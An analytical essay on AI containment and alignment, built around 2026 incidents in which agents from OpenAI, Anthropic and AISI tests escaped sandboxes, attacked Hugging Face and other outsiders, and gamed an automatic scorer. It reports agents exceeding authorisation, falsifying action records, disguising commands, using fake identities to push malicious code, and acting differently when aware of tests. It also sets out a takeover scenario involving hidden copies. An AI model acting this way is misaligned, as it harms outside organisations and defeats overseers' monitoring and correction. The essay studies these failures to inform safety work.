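Developers' own reports on recent models are fairly reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's tests and risks, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents. The rating was still "low" when the company released Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating.

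OpenAI has reported a sharper improvement on its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to attack. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released products, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But according to Transformer, a publication about AI, Astra also much more often mentioned being tested in its chain of thought, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation that did not look like a test. OpenAI lists test awareness among the limits on what its alignment results show.

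Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which two newer models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain at least some of the improvement. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested.

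In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures from the system card and criticises the card for barely estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

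One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative, coming from a couple of days' work on a single task, but they are what one would expect if the newer model took into account whether its conduct was being assessed.

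A safety test is much less informative if harmful agents can recognise it. Suppose, for example, that 10% of agents have a harmful aim, that agents without one pass the test 95% of the time, and that agents with one pass 20% of the time. If an agent passes, the chance that it has a harmful aim falls to about 2%. Now suppose that the harmful agents recognise the test four times out of five and, when they do, pass as often as the others. After a pass, the chance is still about 9%, close to the original 10%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

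*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves only in use. Its claim that no test before release can detect such an agent follows from that definition. Real models are less consistent, and Mythos 5 behaved badly in simulations too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. If a model recognises tests, evaluators can therefore still learn a good deal from a test it fails, but much less from one it passes.

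### Assuming the worst without proof

Security engineers design a system as though one of its components might be hostile. They do not need to settle what it means for the component to intend harm, because they can limit its access without knowing its aims. AISI (2026) applies this approach to its own work, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

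Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose precautions cost the shop £20,000 a year in slower work and would prevent a £5 million loss if its agent acted on a harmful aim. They pay for themselves if the chance of that loss in a given year is above 0.4%. The shop can therefore justify them without believing that its agent is hostile, as long as it cannot put the chance below 0.4%. The real threshold is lower, because many of these precautions also limit the damage from mistakes and hijacking. But if the agent only tidied up product descriptions and could do at most £10,000 of damage a year, the same precautions would cost more than they could save.

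If the agent is harmless, the shop spends that £20,000 on protection against harmful aims the agent does not have. Precautions also burden AI companies and their customers, on a much larger scale. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors all of its tool use for signs of misalignment, and says this takes significant computing power. Anthropic limits what Fable 5.1 will do in cybersecurity, mainly to prevent misuse, and accepts that its filters will block some harmless requests. Some of those requests will come from people trying to fix flaws that an attacker or a hostile agent would exploit.

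## The containment failures of 2026

Until 2026, real incidents had provided little evidence about how well such precautions hold. Between April and September of that year, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models acted against organisations that nobody had told them to interact with. Most of these incidents happened during testing or training, when developers often switch off the protections their customers get.

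### Hugging Face, from May to August

The largest case began inside OpenAI, which in May and June was training several research models it did not plan to release. In many training environments, the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. The managers who later dealt with the consequences did not know that the agents were communicating, or what it meant.

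On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the agents' messages. Its staff then resumed testing without understanding that agents had been using the service to work together.

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks that each require the agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. By 8 July, agents had again got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and from 11 to 13 July a large group of them attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports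 that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. On 20 July, about nine days after the Hugging Face break-in started, OpenAI's staff connected the two events and learned that the company's agents were responsible for both. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

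OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its records for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own. They found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these went on to take part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the agents ran on one of the internal research models, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

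Twelve hundred agents is a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part.

The attack weakened considerably early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the shutdown appears to have been luck rather than containment.

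The company afterwards quarantined the main model's weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### What the agents were trying to do

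The attack grew out of impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. Agents stuck on these soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. OpenAI's automatic scorer did not check how agents had found their answers, so they could have submitted them days earlier and received full marks. But the agents expected such a check and spent days looking for ways to pass off the cheating as honest work. Some tampered with the records of their own actions. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

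Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, 66 in acquiring infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 in helping other agents. These counts are rough because the investigators did not have time to inspect them closely. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

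The agents clearly aimed for a passing score, if an aim is an outcome that a system keeps pursuing by changing its methods. The damage to Hugging Face was a means to that score. One agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed to stop targeting Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection between the company's servers and the test. An agent aiming to damage the company would have had no reason to stop there.

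Some agents did more than their own scores required. OpenAI found that they stopped reasoning about their tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. This is stronger evidence for instrumental convergence than the model's search for money in Anthropic's exercise, because many agents wanted access without a clear idea of how it would help them. But they hoped to use the access to cheat on a test, which is still far from an ambition to gain power in the world.

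The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so they had not simply misunderstood their instructions. One explained its decision by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated because it thought running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorised. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation.

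Some agents refused to take part. One described what the others were doing as "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and a few took destructive steps to stop other agents from transferring private data. So training had left some agents with scruples, even when hundreds of others were taking part. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns only rarely limited what agents did, and the refusals can have done little for Hugging Face because the other agents carried on. No agent warned a human. Only three to six considered it, and some of those decided that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it.

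### Aims, safeguards and response

The causes that OpenAI published fall into three kinds: the agents' aims, safeguards that were not running, and a poor response to early signs.

The main faults in the agents' aims were reward hacking and a refusal to give up. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that it had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. The company thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams, where they are supposed to talk to each other.

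An experiment at Anthropic supports this explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 environments in which models could score well by cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. The experiment was limited to simulations and one company's models, but the results make it plausible that ordinary, unintended flaws in training can make a model willing to do serious harm for a score.

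The second kind of cause was missing safeguards. OpenAI gives its customers' models standing instructions, filters and an automatic review of risky actions, but it applied none of these in the test. It also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, which it used on much of its training and most of its internal coding work but not on these evaluations. The only remaining safeguard was the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and believed to be sound. The company estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because by August OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch this sort of behaviour.

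The third kind of cause was that nobody with enough authority acted on the signs from late May. There may have been other signs. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes how, earlier in the year, OpenAI agents took over a German site that anyone could edit and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. The company confirmed this on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it, and called it misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. OpenAI did not say when it had found out (Fortune, 2026). If the company knew before July, it had already seen agents collaborate in much the same way.

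Only the first of these three causes was a failure of alignment. The other two, the missing safeguards and the slow response, were failures of containment, and they would have left OpenAI just as exposed to agents with a more harmful goal than getting a good score. People disagree about whether the incident was mainly negligence or a new kind of problem, and OpenAI's account contains evidence for both views.

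### The hundredfold estimate

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs inside the ordinary ChatGPT software with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request.

This is evidence that the July behaviour was not typical of what ChatGPT users see. The same model can behave very differently depending on the setup around it, so a company that tests models without their usual protections should expect worse behaviour than it sees in its products.

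This result is much weaker evidence that the production settings would have prevented the attack. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already understood, and the next failure may look different. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Even if the rate of attacks fell a hundredfold, seven of the 700 attackers would remain, and in July a handful of agents found the routes that hundreds of others then followed. Seven agents with few others to help them might have achieved far less, but a retrospective test of individual models cannot show whether they would have.

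Part of the reduction came from the system prompt, which works only on a model inclined to follow it, so that part counts as alignment rather than containment. A model strongly motivated to get Hugging Face's data could ignore the prompt, or obey it until a better opportunity came. OpenAI's automatic review of risky actions is closer to containment, because it does not need the agent's cooperation. OpenAI ran the review on some of the July records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but did not say how many it would have missed.

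### Internet access without an escape

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, so they did not need to escape to reach it. The institute wanted them to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

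Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This means Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. These rates may not apply elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI says its model reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

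In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

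As far as the institute could tell, the deception was a means of solving the institute's challenge. A fault in the instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, which would help explain why they looked for prohibited ones. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute later found that the model would often attack even when it could state that real people would suffer. Together, these findings suggest that the model was pursuing an ordinary goal recklessly. The maintainer who received the messages would have faced much the same problem if the agent had been malicious.

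No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. But the sandbox protected only those systems, and the agents could reach the whole internet even though they were authorized to act only on one simulated network. The institute had not told them which uses of the internet were off limits, because it did not think models with alignment training needed such instructions.

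Detection was late here too, but the response was fast. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded, and that their failure depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. A more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer might have changed the outcome.

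### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

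Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at the AI Security Institute. The difference is weak evidence of how well the models behave, because the institute gave every run internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's test environments had no internet connection that a model could misuse.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued anyway, at one point reaching a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, after persuading itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic's later investigation found recklessness, but no goal beyond the exercise.

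The research model's decision to stop was the best behaviour in any of these cases, but it came after the model had already broken into a company's application, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from a single example. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, only the model's own judgement was left to protect outsiders, and it failed in five of the six runs and worked late in the other.

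### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Some had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information.

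TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate escape on 20 September. An agent in training, tasked with searching for information, first used its assigned search tool and tried unsuccessfully to reach search engines directly. It then got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's technical report, cited by 吴 (2026) in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and the run ended after two and a half hours.

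The agent seems to have been trying to finish its search, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. In July OpenAI had needed more than a week to notice that its agents were attacking another company. This time it noticed the escape in 15 minutes, but stopping the agent took ten times as long, and TechSpot reported in its headline that the kill switch failed. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. This agent was looking for help from a chatbot and did little with the extra two hours, but one with a harmful aim could have used them to copy data or damage other systems.

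OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also said it expected to have to pause again.

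## Why alignment alone may not be enough, and which half should come first

In most of the 2026 incidents, training had not stopped the agents from acting against outsiders, and the limits around the agents did not stop them either. A developer could respond by working on the agents' aims or by working on the limits. The case for having limits at all, rather than putting everything into better training, has four premises:

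1. Nobody can yet confirm that a capable system's aims are good.
2. Companies and governments will use such systems anyway.
3. A system needs means as well as aims to do harm.
4. People can test limits on a system's means without knowing its aims.

### Trusting a system nobody can vouch for

The first premise may seem unfair. Employers can't confirm an employee's aims either, so they rely on references and a trial period. A popular AI model has a much longer record than any job applicant. If it has completed 100,000 tasks without trying to harm anyone, it should have earned some trust.

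A record of tasks completed without a harmful act is some evidence that a model rarely acts harmfully, and a rule of thumb from statistics helps estimate how rarely. If an event happens at rate p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without the event, we can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. For 100,000 tasks without a harmful act, that means a rate below roughly 1 in 33,000. A model that does ten million tasks a year could still commit up to about 300 harmful acts a year within that limit.

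The calculation also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, or that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, breaks this assumption. References can mislead an employer in the same way, but a bad employee is only one person, while a fault in a model's aims is present in every copy.

As for the second premise, people may not give important work to systems they cannot trust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how people will behave, such as which defendants will reoffend. They found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and thought safety was a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous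 reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having any say. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures don't measure how heavily people rely on AI, only how many have tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

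The incidents of 2026 made this disagreement less important, because most of the agents involved were still in training or testing and did not first have to be adopted by a hospital or law firm. A developer has to run a model to find out how it behaves, so the second premise holds inside AI companies however cautious everyone else is. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they gave too little attention to risks during development and evaluation in their original essay, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

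Governments could still make the premise false by forbidding the most powerful systems. Competition makes that difficult, because a developer that stops alone may fall behind. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. Restraint is possible, since OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. But a ban on new systems would not remove the ones already running, and OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

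### Means, and how to test them

The third premise is almost self-evident, but the means of doing harm may be too ordinary to take away. Even advice is a means of doing harm if people follow it. Access that looks harmless for one agent may become dangerous when hundreds of agents pool theirs. Dynomight argues that an AI vastly smarter than people would eventually find a way to gain more and more power if it could interact with the world at all.

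Limits can help even if they don't block every way to cause harm, because they can add steps to a harmful plan. A plan with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time works about 33% of the time. Adding two obstacles that each stop half of all attempts would cut this to about 8%. However, an agent that could make 30 independent attempts without anyone noticing would still succeed at least once about 92% of the time, so these obstacles help much more if someone is watching.

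Some useful limits are also outside the system and its developer's computers. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* lists strengthening the wider world's defences as one way to limit an AI's options. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords. Email filters and browsers that block malicious websites do more to prevent it than restricting what people or AI models can write would. Those defences work whoever sends the email, even if the sender is running a copied model on a private computer.

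Containment has its clearest advantage over alignment on the fourth premise. The online shop can ask a security tester to log in with its coding agent's credentials and try to delete the backups. It has no equally direct way to test the agent's aims. The shop could tell the agent to act as if it were malicious, but that would not show whether it actually is.

Security advisers already recommend this kind of testing. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) suggests checking whether agents can keep probing a company's defences, reuse credentials or communicate between sessions. It also recommends planning for agents that pursue legitimate objectives in unintended ways, so companies can follow the advice without deciding whether their agents mean harm.

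One objection is that testing today's model may reveal little about the next one. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* points out that future models may run inside very different software, and that a model that keeps learning while in use might collude with others more easily. The essay raises similar doubts about alignment experiments, and suggests that both kinds of experiment may be useful mainly because they make researchers think through the details.

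The testers may also be AI models themselves. A model with a harmful aim might deliberately do badly when asked to find weaknesses in its own sandbox, so the developer would need to know its aims after all. Using human testers and unrelated models reduces this problem, at least while they are about as good at finding weaknesses as the model they replace. Carlsmith thinks that overseeing superintelligent agents effectively would probably require help from AI with superhuman abilities, and people would need some way to use that AI safely.

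Tests also find only the weaknesses that someone looks for. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that failed in July. The fourth premise is therefore true mainly as a comparison. Limits are easier to test than aims, but passing a test does not prove that a limit will hold. This is enough to justify a second line of defence but not to justify neglecting the first, and it leaves open how to divide effort between them.

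### Which half should come first

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has argued for containment since at least 2023, when he headed the start-up Inflection AI. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that he wanted governments to license powerful AI systems to keep them under human control. In January 2026 he complained on X that the industry was confusing containment with alignment. "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely," he wrote, as quoted in the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*.

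His reason is that nobody can steer a system they do not control. This is persuasive as a rule about what to work on first. A company can correct a model's aims by retraining it, but only while the company still decides which version runs. The rule matters most early in training.

Putting containment first is harder with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. He added that people would have to keep doing both forever. If containment must come first and nobody knows how to achieve it, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build such a system yet.

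Suleyman seems to accept that containment cannot replace alignment. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that could "run away from us", and described both containment and alignment as "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools. He prefers AI that specialises in fields such as medicine, which he expects to be easier to contain and align.

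Kapoor and Narayanan think further investment in control is likely to achieve more than further investment in alignment. By "control" they mean security for AI agents, which is close to containment. They argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and that companies had put too little emphasis on using them. They want more research, more work on turning existing techniques into usable tools, and organisational changes to make sure companies adopt the tools.

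They are more worried than they were in 2025, when they wrote that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and that, as agents improve, people will be able to control them only with adequate investment.

The simple formula for risk helps explain their preference. Halving either the chance of harmful aims or the chance that containment fails halves the risk, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easier to halve. If a company has already built a monitoring system but left it off during testing, switching it on reduces risk with little effort. Once every company has taken the easy steps, the next improvement may need years of research, and containment may no longer be the better use of effort.

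In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Xu applies the same reasoning to people. He argues that researchers should move between alignment and control until an extra researcher would reduce the risk by the same amount in either field. His guess, which he calls naive, is that this would divide them about equally.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control belongs in a safety plan but thinks it suits the early stage, when AI is close to human level. In the group's scenario, a mediocre control system helps keep humanity alive long enough to find something better. Writing before the incidents, the group objected to the idea that control without alignment would be enough for far more capable systems.

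To explain why, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password protects against everyone except Mossad. The group thinks a hostile superintelligence would be more like Mossad, and that the better plan is to avoid having such an enemy. It adds that intelligence agencies, unlike most computer security teams, treat the loyalty of their own people as central. The CIA, for example, worries about whether its employees are Russian spies no matter how good its security rules are.

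The comparison is good, but it also supports containment. Intelligence agencies restrict which secrets each officer can see, because they know their loyalty checks sometimes fail. The comparison mostly shows that an organisation with a capable insider needs both loyalty checks and limits on access.

Dynomight goes further and calls restrictions "hopeless" against an AI that is vastly smarter than people and wants to hurt them. This is one step in an argument that the hard part of AI safety is making AI want what people want. Dynomight gives the argument about a 35% chance of being correct and another 25% chance of being wrong but having the right conclusion, which puts the conclusion at about 60%. Since the claim about restrictions concerns vastly smarter systems, Kapoor and Narayanan could still be right about where to spend money in 2026.

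The disagreement is largely about how long the early stage will last. The AI Futures Project expected AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect its effects to arrive more gradually. People also disagree about whether work on the early stage will be useful later. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that scheming by early systems is only a small part of the risk to humanity's survival, and that most of the danger comes from superintelligence, which control research does not aim to address.

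That may be right about where most of the danger is, but the early stage still has to go well. If an early system took over its developer's computers, nobody there could solve the later problem. It therefore makes sense to require containment before running a powerful system, but alignment research may take many years, so it cannot wait until containment is finished.

### Negligence or a new kind of problem

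The incidents did not settle this debate, because people drew different lessons from them. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that security practitioners mostly blamed a lack of basic precautions, while the AI safety community mostly saw a crisis for alignment.

Jake Williams, a security expert quoted by IANS, called OpenAI's conduct "nothing short of negligence". He said the company's security team knew agents were exploiting an internal service and still did not add the monitoring that would have caught them doing it again. His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thought OpenAI's report made the company look worse because it revealed so many missing controls. Many people without a security background had the same reaction. One asked online why OpenAI had not just disconnected its test machines from the internet.

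Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, was much more worried about the agents. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps a test designed for several agents. She had also assumed that they were trying to steal the answers. The scale of the cooperation and the effort that went into deceiving the scorer surprised her. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as though it was running one command while it ran another.

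Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. She thought that after another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They could bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could end up controlling the company, and governments might by then depend on the company's models.

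The "50%" conveys how alarmed Cotra was more than how close the danger is, because nobody has a scale on which takeover is 100%. She also forecast that agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden group within six months, by about the end of February 2027. That forecast is more specific but will be hard to check, because a company that finds no hidden group may have missed one.

Cotra and her critics also disagree about what it means that the agents were caught. "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get," she said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. She fears that later agents will hide their actions better and that companies may hide the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged that the misbehaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. They would expect this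 if AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to respond.

Cotra has the better argument on this point. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from human investigators, so their clumsiness is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden. But Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the public reaction was fierce even though the harm was fairly small. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the findings renewed discussion of whether lawmakers should do more to pace the development of the most advanced models.

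Negligence would explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they tried to attack another company, which is what Cotra's account is mostly about. Both explanations can be correct, and OpenAI concluded that it needed to invest more in alignment and control as well as in security.

Future evidence could show which reading is better. If companies adopt the basic precautions and serious incidents become rare even as agents become more capable, the security practitioners will look right. So far the evidence is mixed. When an agent escaped in September, OpenAI's monitoring worked quickly, but the boundary had failed and stopping the agent took hours. Cotra's reading would gain support if agents got past well-run precautions, conspired on tasks they could have done honestly, or tried to deceive the people investigating them.

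It could also help to remove the rewards for cheating from training and see whether the secret cooperation disappears. If it did, the problem would look like a training mistake that other companies could avoid. If the cooperation persisted, it would look more like something that capable agents tend to develop. To judge any of this, outsiders would need companies to publish the incidents, how many runs they had made, and which safeguards were on.

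If the security practitioners are right to blame negligence, containment could work better than it did in this case, but it will probably still fall short in practice. It depends on people configuring it properly, watching it and acting on alarms. If one of the best-funded companies in the field left its main safeguards off while testing agents for their hacking ability, less careful companies will probably do the same.

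### False confidence and lost pressure

Containment could also make things worse if people trust it too much. A company whose sandbox has never failed may give its agents more access or pay less attention to their aims. But the sandbox may have held only because earlier models weren't capable of escaping, and it may not hold a more capable one. OpenAI's trust in its sandbox during the July tests is an example.

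A company can reduce this danger by being specific about what its evidence covers. Saying that a sandbox is secure encourages false confidence. The company could instead report that its testers failed to get out in two weeks, using last spring's model and no internet access, so that anyone can see when the result is out of date. It also helps to assume that a boundary will eventually fail and to keep monitoring what happens inside it. These measures would not help much if the company's managers ignored the stated limits of the evidence, as they may under competitive pressure.

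Good containment might also remove the pressure to solve alignment. A commenter on Xu's proposal, *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, argues that better control makes AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race between developers and makes a pause harder. Developers would then probably use controlled but unaligned systems to help control the next, more powerful ones. This arrangement would become more fragile with each generation, and the systems would still be unaligned.

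Someone replying in the same discussion thinks this is unlikely for the research they would most like to see more of. That is plausible for some work, such as a method for catching a model that is secretly planning a takeover, which may do little for sales. It is less plausible for sandboxes and permission systems, which companies buy because they make agents usable.

Still, if agents were left poorly contained to put more pressure on developers to align them, much of the harm would fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, who have no say in how the agents are trained. Containment can also create pressure to align models. Monitoring and restrictions are expensive, so a company that has to keep them has a reason to want a model that needs less of them. But this incentive exists only if someone requires the company to keep the limits until it has good evidence about the model's aims. If the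 company can drop the limits when they become expensive, the objection still holds.

### If the system has moral status

The remaining objection is that containment might wrong the AI system itself. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests matter morally for its own sake, as most people think a dog's do. If an AI system were a moral patient, confining it, reading its reasoning and switching it off might all need a justification beyond convenience.

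Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient but thinks the issue is "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman (2026) quotes this passage in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* to attack it. He denies that AI systems are conscious, feel anything or have preferences of their own. He argues that consciousness probably depends on biology because it evolved to help organisms stay alive, and that language models have no bodies to keep in a stable condition.

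Suleyman also thinks Anthropic's approach is circular, because a model trained on a text that describes its moral status as uncertain will express that uncertainty, which reveals nothing about its inner life. He is right that the model's statements are poor evidence, but that does not show it has no inner life. Suleyman says the science of consciousness is not settled, so his flat denial goes further than his argument supports.

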